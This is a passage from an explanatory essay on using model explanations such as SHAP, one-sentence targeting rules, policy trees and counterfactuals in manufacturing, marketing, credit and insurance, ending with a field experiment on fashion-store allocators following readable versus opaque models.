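where *x* are the wafer's actual measurements, *D* is their number and *b* are stand-in values for the measurements still to come. The stand-ins come mainly from wafers that shared many steps with this one in the same lot. For the phone customer, the equivalent would be to add contract and tenure in one fixed order instead of averaging over both orders.

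The data in Albany were much sparser than in Lenzburg, with 572 wafers, 23,498 measurement items and 94% of the values missing. Filling the gaps from related wafers let the classifier catch 80% of the bad wafers instead of 75%. Plots of the accumulating score showed jumps at certain steps, which Miyaguchi and colleagues read as possible causes of the defects. They think the factory could have stopped work on some defective wafers months earlier.

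Idé and Miyaguchi use no fixed reference. After each step, they estimate the best final result still possible, and they attribute to the step the amount by which it worsens that result. On data from 787 wafers, the predicted and actual defect densities (on a logarithmic scale) had a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an earlier method. For two wafers, the largest jumps matched unusually long waits at particular machines, and the researchers suspected that one of these was the main cause. Neither paper reports shortening a wait or changing a machine to see whether the defects went away.

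The objection about the reference hardly undermines the choice of machines at Hitachi ABB. If the model is additive, changing the reference shifts the scores of all machines at a process by the same amount, so the best machine stays the best. With interactions this holds only approximately, but the gaps between good and bad machines were more than ten points.

The objection about order is more serious for the ranking of processes. If an implantation machine leaves particles on a wafer and a later inspection counts them, SHAP divides the credit between the two steps, and engineers may investigate the wrong one. The experiment largely answers the objection for the etching process, but it can't show whether one of the other 198 processes should have ranked higher.

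### When the explanation names a setting

Rerouting was necessary because nobody could set the important parameters, but engineers at another chip factory were able to set theirs. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on IBM's software for explaining models, describes a manufacturer that used a model to estimate the quality of chips during etching. The engineers wanted a small decision tree that they could read, and IBM used information from a neural network to make such a tree about 13% more accurate. Its top features were certain pressures, certain acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%, though the paper describes no control group. The engineer could act on the explanation almost directly, but still had to decide which values to aim for.

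In some plants, software calculates the recommended settings, and the explanation comes afterwards. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* explains such recommendations for a machine that crushes ore between two rolls. A physical model predicts throughput and fineness, and an optimiser uses it to choose the pressure and speed. In one example, the optimiser lowered the pressure by 3 bar. The explanation attributed a drop of 3.5 bar to the operator's wish for a coarser product and a rise of 0.5 bar to coarser ore. The operator can use these numbers to check whether the recommended action is sensible, and doesn't have to derive an action from them. Hitachi ABB had no physical model of its 200 processes, so its engineers had to work out the action from the explanation.

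A third approach skips feature relevance and estimates the effect of the action. Schwarz, Schacht and Spindler (2024), in *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning*, study a maker of white LEDs that can rework a lot partway through production. Reworking costs money, and the company must decide before it knows the final yield. They use double machine learning, the method that Dillon and colleagues applied to advertising, to estimate how much reworking would raise the yield of each lot, and recommend it where the gain justifies the cost. On real production data, they estimate a 2–3% improvement in yield. The company must name the action in advance, so Hitachi ABB couldn't have used this method at the start, when nobody knew which of the 200 processes to change. It would have suited the second step, the choice between machines.

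The people behind the Hitachi ABB study have since moved in this direction. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026), which Feuerriegel co-wrote, states that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble separating causes inside a model from causes in the world. Senoner co-founded EthonAI, which sells software for finding the causes of production faults. According to Siemens' *When machines understand their own mistakes*, the software uses a graph that links the process variables to help identify cause and effect as well as correlations, and eight Siemens factories use it. Siemens reports up to 80% less scrap, but it doesn't say what it compared the factories with, and it is both a customer and a seller of the software through its own marketplace.

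## Sending promotions by a rule of one sentence

A company that has run a randomised trial can skip the explanation and search directly for the rule that would have earned the most. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) does this for a shop's coupons, but requires that an employee be able to say the whole rule in one sentence. It then measures how much profit this requirement costs.

The data come from an American retailer that sells mainly electronics. In late 2003 it mailed a coupon for ten dollars off the next purchase to a random half of 176,961 households. It had about 150 features describing each household's past purchases. Only 3.6% of households bought anything that December, but the coupon raised sales by an average of $2.68 per household. Zhang assumes that the retailer earns 45 cents on each dollar of sales and pays 37 cents for postage. Mailing a coupon therefore pays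 off if it raises a household's expected sales by more than 82 cents (0.37 / 0.45).

### Rules that fit into one sentence

One of Zhang's example rules targets customers who live in Chicago and have not bought anything for thirty days. Such a rule counts as comprehensible if it is transparent, complete and conversational. It is transparent if people can follow its logic, and complete if the sentence is the whole policy for every customer. It is conversational if an employee can say it to a customer, which Zhang takes to mean at most five clauses. A long list of rules can be transparent and complete, but it is too long for an employee to say to a customer. A feature-relevance explanation is not complete, because the model still makes the decision.

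Zhang's first condition excludes rules like "Send the coupon if the estimated uplift exceeds 82 cents." The sentence is short, but nobody can see how the model arrives at the estimate.

The clauses come from the features. A yes-or-no feature is already a clause. Zhang divides amounts into zero, low and high, splitting low from high at the median of the households that spent anything. In November, for example, 97% of households had spent nothing, and the median among the rest was $129.99. The sentence can negate any clause and join clauses with "and", "or" or an exclusive "or" (one or the other but not both).

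### The search

With 150 features and three clauses for each, there are 450 clauses, or 900 with their negations. A three-clause sentence also needs two connectives, which makes about 6.5 billion candidates. Zhang estimates that checking them all would take more than three weeks, so the paper uses a greedy search. It keeps the best single clause, tries it with every connective and second clause, keeps the best combination, and adds a third clause in the same way. This reduces the search to about 6,300 candidates for three clauses.

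The greedy search can miss the best sentence, because the best single clause may not belong to the best group of three. The loss seems small, though. For two clauses, where Zhang could also check every combination, the best sentence earned less than a cent more per household than the greedy one on the data used for the search.

The value of a candidate rule is the average profit of the households whose random assignment matched it. Sapru used the same method for retention messages. Zhang searched on 80% of the data and measured profits on the other 20%.

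The best one-sentence rule with three clauses is to send the coupon to households that bought many items at Christmas over the last two years and did not spend much in spring, or that spent little during last year's holiday promotion. "Many" means two or more items, "much" means at least $200, and "little" means less than the median but more than nothing. The rule needs these definitions because an employee who counted households that spent nothing as spending "little" would probably mail the coupon to most of the list.

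### Trees that choose an action

Policy trees are another kind of readable rule. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, developed a method for finding the best rule among those an organisation is able to use. They mention police officers and emergency medics, who may need a simple decision tree in the field. An ordinary tree splits the cases where the split best predicts the outcome. A policy tree splits them where treating the two sides differently brings the largest gain. It maximises

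$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(2\pi(x_i)-1\bigr)\,\hat{\Gamma}_i$$

where *π(xᵢ)* is 1 if the rule treats case *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *Γ̂ᵢ* estimates how much that case gains from treatment. Each case adds its gain to the sum if the rule treats it and subtracts its gain if the rule leaves it out.

Suppose a shop has four equally common kinds of household and has mailed a coupon to a random half of each. The profits in the table are invented and are net of postage.

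| Household | Profit without coupon | Profit with coupon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customer, lives nearby | $9 | $8 | −$1 |
| Regular customer, lives far away | $7 | $9 | +$2 |
| Occasional customer, lives nearby | $2 | $1 | −$1 |
| Occasional customer, lives far away | $1 | $3 | +$2 |

An ordinary tree, which predicts profit, splits households by whether they buy regularly, because regular customers bring in $8.25 on average and occasional ones $1.75. It ignores distance, since nearby and distant households both average $5. But the coupon raises profit by an average of 50 cents in both the regular and occasional groups, so a shop that uses this tree would mail everyone and earn $5.25 per household. A policy tree splits on distance, so the shop mails only the distant households and earns $5.75. A SHAP chart for the model that predicts profit would put regular buying at the top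 and distance near the bottom, pointing the manager to the wrong feature.

Athey and Wager tried policy trees on a job-training programme in California. A tree with two levels of splits did nearly as well as an unrestricted causal forest, a random forest adapted to estimate effects. Trees with a single split were less stable. Of ten built on overlapping parts of the data, six assigned training to high-school graduates and four to people with children.

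*Optimal multi-action treatment allocation* (2023) reports a field test with immigrants eligible for citizenship. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of information and encouragement or to a control group, and built a three-level policy tree from the results. They then assigned people in the former control group to one of the three treatments, either by the tree or at random. The tree did slightly better than the best single treatment.

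### The price of the sentence

Zhang compares the one-sentence rule with several opaque policies. One uses a neural network that learns directly which households to mail. The others use a second network, a causal forest or a lasso to estimate the coupon's effect on each household, and mail the households where that effect exceeds 82 cents.

| Who gets the coupon | Expected profit per household | Standard error |
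|---|---|---|
| Households chosen directly by a neural network | $3.03 | $0.24 |
| Households chosen by a network's effect estimates | $2.92 | $0.28 |
| Households that fit the best three-clause sentence | $2.80 | $0.27 |
| Households chosen by a causal forest | $2.78 | $0.26 |
| Households chosen by a policy tree with two levels | $2.72 | $0.25 |
| Households chosen by a lasso | $2.70 | $0.27 |
| Everyone | $2.42 | $0.23 |

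The one-sentence rule earns 23 cents less than the best network, which earns $3.03, a loss of 7.5%. This percentage makes the loss look small because much of the $3.03 comes from households that would have bought without a coupon. The network earns 61 cents more than mailing everyone, and the rule earns 38 cents more, so the rule keeps 62% of the gain from targeting.

The one-sentence rule and the network both select about 18% of households for mailing. Not mailing the other 82% saves about 30 cents of postage per household, so most of the rule's 38-cent gain could come from sending fewer letters. The rest may come from not giving ten-dollar coupons to households that would have bought anyway.

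All of these figures are uncertain. When the sentence has three or more clauses, its profit does not differ significantly from the network's, so the profit lost by using a comprehensible rule could be close to zero or perhaps twice the estimated 23 cents. Zhang also dropped the 0.29% of households that spent more than $800, which reduces noise but excludes households based on an outcome that the coupon may have influenced.

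The two policies earn similar profits from largely different households. They agree on 75.9% of households, but mainly because both leave most households out. Two policies that each picked 18% of households at random would agree on about 70%. Only about a third of the households that the one-sentence rule selects are also on the network's list.

Zhang justifies accepting a lower profit by the "right to explanation" in the EU's data protection law, although lawyers still dispute what it requires. Losing 23 cents per customer on 10 million customers comes to $2.3 million per campaign. Zhang compares this with a $20 million fine and an assumed 10% chance of having to pay it, or an expected $2 million. On these figures a company might prefer to risk the fine, but the 10% is a guess, and at a slightly higher probability the expected fine would exceed the lost profit.

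### Writing the rule from an opaque model

The usual alternative is to train an opaque model, explain it and write a rule from the explanation. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) applies SHAP to an uplift model for marketing and finds that features f8, f6 and f2 account for most of the variation in customers' responses. The paper calls this an "actionable signal" for selecting features, but nobody could write a mailing rule from it, even if the features had names. Like all such rankings, it omits the direction of the effects, and it doesn't show how the three features combine. In *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning* (2023), a plot of individual SHAP values does show direction, with larger effects for men and for middle-aged people. But the paper says it is unclear whether SHAP values suit this use, and someone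 would still have to decide where middle age begins.

Zhang tests a more careful version of this approach. Zhang searches for the three-clause sentence that best copies the network's decisions, weighting each disagreement by the money at stake, instead of reading attributions. The resulting sentence, which also copies the network's mistakes, earned $2.59 per household, 21 cents less than the one Zhang found directly. The comparison somewhat favours the direct search because that search used 80% of the data. For the copy, Zhang trained the network on 40% and fitted the sentence to it on another 40%.

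Acharva and Yener (2026), in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints*, had better results with copying. They used health data to estimate how much each person's risk of diabetes would fall without obesity or without high blood sugar, and how much the risk of poor sleep would fall without a history of smoking. They then trained small decision trees and small random forests to reproduce these estimates, and gave the hypothetical treatment to at most 70% of the people with the condition. One rule gives priority to obese people with at most three pregnancies and a high score for family history of diabetes, whose estimated risk falls by 45 percentage points.

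Copying lowered the share of people without the illness by at most 1.1 percentage points. For obesity, the tree and the causal forest it copied both reached about 78.5%. But two of the three test groups had only about 300 people, and the margins of error were around six points, so the true loss could be much larger. Simple groupings, including one that clustered people without using outcome data, did about as well as the copies.

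A budget also causes a problem for any rule with few groups. Everyone in a group has the same score, so if the money runs out partway through a group, its members have to be chosen for treatment by lottery. In one of the trees, 60% of such a group got the treatment. Near the budget cut-off, the copies often ranked people differently from the original model. The treatments are also hypothetical, since nobody can undo a history of smoking.

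### A readable rule that is also fair

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) measures the same kind of loss for unemployed people in Switzerland. The policy assigns each person to a programme such as a computer course or vocational training, and the outcome is how many of the following 31 months the person spends in work.

| Policy | Months in work |
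|---|---|
| Opaque model | 18.17 |
| Policy tree without sex and nationality | 17.88 |
| Policy tree adjusted for fairness | 17.88 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 |
| Caseworkers' actual assignments | 14.53 |

The readable trees do about 0.3 months, or 1.6%, worse than the opaque model, and requiring fairness as well makes almost no further difference. But the opaque model gains only 0.30 months over sending everyone to a computer course, and the trees gain 0.01, so they lose nearly all of the benefit of targeting. Sending everyone to the course is also simpler and treats everyone equally. The caseworkers' figure is not a fair comparison, because limited budgets meant that they placed only a quarter of people in any programme.

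Fairness here means that a person's chance of getting each programme doesn't depend on sex or nationality. Leaving these two features out of the tree doesn't achieve this, because age, earnings and qualifications differ between the groups. Bearth and colleagues therefore rank people within their own group, build the tree on the ranks and convert the cut-offs back into years and francs. This greatly weakened the link between group and programme but didn't remove it. The result is a separate tree for each of four groups, so a Swiss man and a foreign woman with the same earnings can end up in different courses, and an official would have to explain the difference to both of them.

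### Whom to mail, but not why

With the one-sentence rule, a manager knows which households to mail but not why they respond. Zhang guesses that households that concentrate their spending on Christmas may be more sensitive to prices, and that those that spent little last year may have forgotten the shop or gone to a competitor. The trial tested none of these guesses, and the small overlap with the network's list is another reason not to treat the rule's conditions as causes.

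The manager may not need to know why the rule works to decide who should get this coupon this December, because the trial tested that directly. The retailer can also check the rule every year without understanding it, by sending the coupon to a few randomly chosen households that the rule excludes and withholding it from a few that it includes.

The reason matters when the retailer wants to change the offer. If the households that spent little last year have forgotten the shop, a postcard without a coupon might work as well and cost less. A trial with a third group that gets only the postcard would show whether it does.

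Others object to having a single rule for everyone. *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (2026) fits a separate readable model for each patient. On its medical data, these models led to lower expected toxicity than single linear rules did. They also led to lower expected toxicity than the opaque model they approximate, though that difference may be partly due to chance. A doctor can discuss such a model with the patient it describes, but a shop assistant who has to tell two customers why only one of them got a coupon needs a rule that covers both.

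If the retailer tells customers the rule, competitors learn which households it finds profitable, and customers may change their behaviour to qualify. A household that put off its spring purchases to get ten dollars off in December would qualify, but the retailer would lose money on that household.

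## Credit and insurance: relevant features that cannot be changed

A bank often has to justify rejecting a loan, while a shop rarely has to tell a household why it got no coupon. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that SHAP and LIME are poorly suited to justifying a rejection. Both methods divide a model's score among its features, but a feature can add a lot to the score without affecting the decision the bank has to explain.

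### A large weight and no effect

One of their examples has three unnamed yes-or-no features. Suppose they are warning signs on a card payment, which are that it is foreign, that it went to a casino and that it is large. Being foreign and going to a casino each add 1 point to the score. A large amount adds nothing by itself, but adds 10 points if the payment is foreign and another 10 if it went to a casino. The system flags every payment with at least 1 point.

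| Warning signs present | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Amount only | 0 | No |
| Country only, or casino only | 1 | Yes |
| Country and casino | 2 | Yes |
| Amount and one of the others | 11 | Yes |
| All three | 22 | Yes |

For a payment with all three signs, adding the amount last raises the score by 20, adding it second raises it by 10, and adding it first does not change it. Each position occurs in two of the six orders, so the SHAP value of the amount is 10. The country and the casino get 6 each. The amount therefore has the largest SHAP value, yet in every row of the table the flag depends only on the country and the casino. A manager who told the system to ignore amounts in order to reduce false alarms would get the same alarms.

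One can also compute SHAP values for the decision itself, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. The amount then gets 0, and the country and the casino get 0.5 each. These values are still ambiguous, because they would be the same in a system that flags only payments with both signs. Removing either sign would lift the flag in that system, but here the flag stays unless both are removed. A feature can also have a SHAP value of zero even if removing it would reverse the decision, because its positive and negative effects can cancel out when averaged over the orders in which features are added.

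Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer counterfactual explanations of the decision. Each explanation is a set of features. Setting all of them to default values, such as their averages, reverses the decision, but setting only some of them does not.

### Three business cases

They compared this approach with SHAP in three simulated businesses. One used data from Lending Club, an American platform for loans between individuals. A logistic regression estimated each applicant's probability of default, and the simulated lender rejected everyone whose estimate was above 23%. The loan amount had the largest SHAP value for all four rejected applicants whom the paper examines. But one applicant, who wanted $28,000, had six counterfactual explanations, and another with the same top features had fifteen. The only explanation these two applicants shared was that the loan was too large.

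For the applicant with fifteen explanations, the researchers then considered only the loan amount and the income, which an applicant might be able to change. Each had a SHAP value of 0.5, and changing either was enough to reverse the decision. When the threshold was 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant had to change both, but each SHAP value was still 0.5.

The next case was an advertising campaign for people over 50, based on the pages that 587,745 Facebook users had liked. The model used 10,822 pages as features, so SHAP had to estimate its values from a sample of feature combinations. For a 34-year-old user whom the model had wrongly targeted, five runs of SHAP produced five different top-three lists, and only Paul McCartney's page appeared in all of them. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found that the user would not have seen the advertisement if they had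 not liked that page.

In the last case, a veterans' organisation chose which households to ask for donations. One model predicted the probability of a gift and another its size, and the system sent letters to the 5% of households with the highest product of the two. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of gift size, but it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the household's selection. SHAP values for two separate models do not show which features led to a household being selected.

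They advise managers to choose default values that fit the question. A manager who wants to know why the bank rejected an application can compare it with the average one, but the applicant needs a comparison with similar people whom the bank accepted. A manager deciding which targeting data to keep buying should rebuild the model without each source in turn. Managers can also assign a penalty to changing each feature, so that the search tries changes with low penalties first and never suggests that an applicant change sex.

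The researchers built all three systems for the comparison, and nobody acted on any of the explanations. Some of the counterfactuals also describe impossible cases. Every loan in the Lending Club data had the same interest rate and term, so the monthly instalment was a fixed share of the amount. The explanation "The loan is too large" means the model would accept a smaller loan with the same instalment, which no lender offers.

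### Which changes are possible

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, rule out such cases with actionability constraints, which state how each feature can change. Age can't change, a count of late payments must be a whole number, and someone who owns a home can't also rent it. Constraints can also link features, so that if an account gets three years older, its owner does too.

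The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of its permitted changes that would get the applicant approved. For feature *j* of applicant *x*, it is

$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{1}{|R_j(x)|} \sum_{x' \in R_j(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = \text{approved}]$$

where *Rⱼ(x)* is the set of versions of the applicant that one can reach by changing feature *j*, along with anything that necessarily changes with it. The bold 1 counts as one if the model approves that version and as zero if it doesn't.

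The paper's example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor, whom the model rejects.

| Change | Model's decision |
|---|---|
| Two loans | Approved |
| One loan | Rejected |
| No loans | Approved |
| Add a guarantor | Approved |

Two of the three permitted changes to the number of loans succeed, so that feature's score is 2/3. The guarantor's score is 1, and age scores 0 because it has no permitted changes. The scores depend on which changes the analyst permits. If this applicant could not pay off the last loan, the score for loans would fall to 1/2.

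### Reasons that lead nowhere

American law has required lenders since the 1970s to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. The consumer protection agency said in 2022 that the requirement also applies to complex models. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the requirement still stands, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). Lenders often list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores as the reasons.

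Cheon and colleagues tested this practice on data about 5,842 people with home-equity credit lines, loans secured on the borrower's house. For each rejected applicant, they listed the four highest-scoring features and checked whether changing any one of them alone could lead to approval. With a logistic regression, 92.7% of the LIME lists and 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no such feature. The results were similar for a gradient boosting model.

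| Share of rejected applicants | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Could get approval by changing one feature | 41.0% | 25.3% |
| Would have to change two or more | 36.8% | 21.6% |
| Could not get approval by any permitted change | 22.2% | 53.1% |
| LIME list has no feature that works alone | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| SHAP list has no feature that works alone | 77.3% | 82.3% |
| The same for LIME after removing fixed features | 76.8% | 80.0% |
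| The same for SHAP after removing fixed features | 70.3% | 79.6% |

These percentages make the lists look worse than they are. Under the logistic regression, no single change worked for 59% of the rejected applicants, so no method could have named a useful feature for them. Among the other 41%, SHAP named at least one useful feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%, which is still poor, especially for LIME.

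Deleting age and other fixed features and listing the next four helped only a little, for several reasons. People can generally change their number of loans, but someone who has none can't reduce it. Changing a feature that contributes a lot to the score may not be enough on its own to move the score past the threshold. And no list can help the 22.2% whom the model would reject whatever they did. On a smaller set of German credit data, the SHAP lists for the logistic regression did not contain a single useful feature for anyone, although 74.2% of the rejected applicants could have obtained approval with one change. Removing the fixed features raised the share of lists with a useful feature to about 35%.

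Lists based on responsiveness scores necessarily contained only useful features, because the scores select exactly the features that pass the test. Such lists would also leave most of these applicants without any reasons, which the law does not allow. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation, under which lenders must disclose the factors the model actually scored and may not leave out a principal reason. A lender could add responsive features to the notice but not replace the principal reasons with them.

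Even a responsive feature can mislead an applicant who doesn't know how far to change it, or in which direction. In another data set, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of the available credit whom the model would approve at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, a change in income would lead to approval only if income fell by at least 581. A bank shouldn't give applicants that as advice, but it is a good reason for the bank's staff to repair the model.

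*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify what to do to change the decision. It introduces seven questions to test this, such as whether a person can find at least one feasible action and break it into steps. Participants judged explanations of hypothetical loan decisions and of predictions that an employee would resign, and found those that recommended specific steps the most actionable. The study did not include SHAP or LIME, and it measured how actionable the explanations seemed, since participants did not have to carry out the steps.

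### One house in Florida

Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, applied the same distinction to flood insurance. They trained a gradient boosting model on 57,832 Florida claims to predict the loss ratio, which is the damage divided by the insured value. A policyholder can change three of the model's eleven features: whether the building is elevated, the type of basement, and whether all the contents are on the lowest floor.

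One policyholder's building was not elevated and had a crawlspace below ground, with all the contents on the lowest floor. The model predicted a loss ratio of 0.40, against an average of about 0.32. Six of the ten largest SHAP contributions came from features the policyholder couldn't act on. Four were the building's age, its number of floors, whether it was a mobile home and whether it was the main residence. The other two were categories of the cause of damage, which nobody knows before the flood. The remaining four contributions, two for the basement and one each for elevation and the contents, added up to about −0.002.

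The model's prediction fell considerably when the researchers changed features of the building, but a policyholder who saw the explanation would conclude that such changes were pointless.

| Change to the building | Predicted loss ratio | Upper bound (80% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Elevate it and remove the crawlspace | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Elevate it | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Turn the crawlspace into a finished basement and move some contents upstairs | 0.23 | 0.45 |
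| Elevate it and turn the crawlspace into a finished basement | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The two results are compatible because SHAP measures contributions against the average prediction. When many others share a risky feature, as with the phone customer's monthly contract, its SHAP value is well below how much the score would drop if the feature were changed.

For the house in Florida, the sum of −0.002 means that the features the owner could change were about as risky as those of an average building in the data. It doesn't show how much safer the building could be.

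The predictions in the table are weak evidence for spending money on changes to the house. The model learned only from buildings that had flooded and suffered losses, so it can't account for floods that never reach an elevated floor. It also rates a finished basement as much safer than a crawlspace, perhaps because houses with finished basements have higher insured values. Only the last change in the table has an upper bound below the current prediction of 0.40, and none has one below the researchers' target of 0.36. In synthetic data on drivers, at most 3.8% of the changes recommended by each of four counterfactual methods met such a target at the upper bound. An insurer that replaced its SHAP lists with counterfactuals would give more specific advice, but following it would not necessarily reduce the damage.

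### Choosing the comparison

SHAP values depend on the baseline, so one can choose a baseline that suits the person asking. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) show a rejected applicant for whom one feature seems to help when the baseline is all the training data. When the baseline is the nearest accepted applicants, the same feature becomes the main reason for the rejection. They consider the first result useful to developers, but the applicant needs the second. Their method uses the 100 nearest accepted cases as the baseline and shows whether each feature should go up or down.

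Tests of the new method used home-equity, Lending Club and wine-quality data, with simulated users who changed the top features in the recommended direction until the model's decision reversed. On all three datasets, the method led to the smaller change more often than the usual baselines did. The simulated users followed the advice perfectly and could change any feature, so a real applicant would gain less.

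Credit regulation does not prescribe what an applicant should be compared with. The official examples use either all applicants or those who only just passed. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using those who only just passed, because the notice should show where the application fell short of approval. Researchers at Wells Fargo illustrated their method with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature, well above what an applicant needs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages SHAP values over several applicants who passed.

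Comparing an applicant with similar people can also go wrong. Fernández-Loría and colleagues predicted a normal value for each feature from the other features of accepted applicants. The $28,000 loan, which was $16,122 above the average, was only $123 above this normal value, and the reason for rejection became an income $32,568 below normal. They conclude that similar applicants ask for similar amounts. But the other features included the monthly instalment, which determines the loan amount when the rate and term are fixed. The regression could hardly have found the amount unusual, so we can learn little about the applicant from the switch from amount to income.

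A good baseline does not solve the problem of interactions either. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 equally, giving the first two features 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either omitted feature would lower the score by 4. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

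### What a lender can use

A manager who sets policy can change things that applicants cannot, such as the approval threshold, the loan sizes on offer, and the model and its features. Features that applicants cannot change therefore still matter to the manager. If a short credit history causes many rejections, the lender could offer smaller loans to people with short histories, though it would need a trial to find out whether they repay.

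The table of rejected applicants also gives the manager a reason to prefer the logistic regression to the gradient boosting model. They rejected almost the same share of people (56.1% and 57.0%), but the gradient boosting model left more than twice as many of those it rejected without any route to approval. The manager could not see this from a SHAP ranking or an accuracy figure. Group counterfactuals, like the common target for five cows, could help a lender give similar applicants consistent advice.

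The best defence of SHAP here is that it serves a different purpose, auditing. An auditor checking whether a model relies on age or sex needs to see these features precisely because nobody can change them, and a method that hides them would remove the evidence. Shanklin and colleagues note that Congress wanted lenders to state their reasons partly to discourage discrimination, which works only if lenders state their real reasons. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-risk system, treats SHAP values as evidence about the model, not as causes of borrowers' behaviour, and averages them to check whether the same features remain important over time.

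This defence is sound, but SHAP values are not enough for an audit. A model can discriminate by sex without using it as a feature, through other features correlated with it. As the small examples showed, a feature with a SHAP value of zero can still decide a case. An auditor can use the ranking to choose where to look first, and should then change the suspect feature in real applications, hold the others fixed and count how many decisions change.

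Counterfactuals can also reveal faults in the model. For another policyholder in Florida, Fernandes Machado and Huang found that elevating the building lowered the predicted loss ratio less than moving some of its contents upstairs. They considered this implausible and suspected that the training data included too few elevated buildings, which made up only 14% of it. An insurer could repeat the exercise across its whole portfolio to find other cases where its prices conflict with what its engineers know about floods.

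## Store deliveries at a fashion company: a readable and an unreadable model compared

A rejected applicant gets an explanation after the decision, but an employee who works with a model every day can use what she knows about it to overrule it. The usual assumption is that people follow a model more readily when they can see how it works. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) tested this in a field experiment at a large fashion company, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. According to Brown's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

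Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. If a store gets too few, it runs out and loses sales. Software recommends a quantity, and the allocator can accept it or choose another. Adherence is how closely people follow such recommendations.

### Two models for one decision

For half of the decisions, the recommendation came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine learning model that used sixteen weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

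An allocator can check the weighted average in her head. In an invented example, a store sold 10, 12 and 20 bags in the last three weeks, and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The average is 2 + 3.6 + 10 = 15.6, so the software recommends 16 bags. If the allocator thinks the 20 was a fluke, she can replace it with 12, get 11.6 and send 12 bags. If customers then want 16, the store loses four sales. A machine learning model might also have recommended 16, but it would have given her no figure to correct.

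When the allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't read and performed better with it. With the readable model, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with ten decision makers, two managers and two employees who had developed the algorithms. When the readable model's recommendation surprised the allocators, they made up a story that linked the sales figures to the recommendation, found a fault in it and overruled the model. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators understood the process less well than they believed. The allocators couldn't do the same with the machine learning model, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues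 call this second influence social proofing.

### What else differed between the models

The two models had "a similar level of performance", according to the paper. The result depends on this, because otherwise the better sales might come from better recommendations. It's a little surprising that a three-week average matched a model that also uses holidays and promotions, especially when demand is uncertain. If the machine learning model was even slightly better, its recommendations account for some of the better sales that the paper attributes to adherence.

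Two models with the same average accuracy can also be wrong about different stores. The weighted average ignores next week's promotion, while the machine learning model includes it. An allocator who knows about the promotion therefore sometimes has a good reason to overrule the weighted average, and some of the difference in adherence may reflect this knowledge. But most of the changes were probably not improvements, because the allocators did worse with the readable model.

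The models differed in two more ways. The allocators' colleagues had helped with the machine learning model, and Brown quotes the researchers as saying that "the combination" of this help and the unreadable formula raised acceptance. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues also write in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that the company was replacing the weighted average with the other model, a recurrent neural network. Allocators may therefore have remembered the older tool's past mistakes. Because the models differed in several ways, the experiment can't show that hiding a formula is enough to make people follow it. For managers, involving the allocators' colleagues seems safer than choosing a model for being unreadable.

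The allocators also did not see a feature-relevance explanation. With the weighted average, they had the entire model and could recompute its output. A SHAP chart for the neural network would have shown how much each week's sales contributed to one recommendation, which isn't enough to recompute it. The chart might still have encouraged the same stories. An allocator who saw that last week's sales had added six bags could have subtracted them, but with less justification than for the weighted average, because changing one week's sales in a neural network may also change the contributions of the other weeks. This is a guess, and the experiment did not test it.

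The study appears to have remained a working paper. The Georgetown University staff page of its first author, Tim DeStefano, lists it only on SSRN, a site where researchers post papers.

### The same predictions with and without the formula

A cleaner test gives everyone the same recommendations and varies only how much of the model they see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four such experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, published at a computing conference in 2021). Their 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression.

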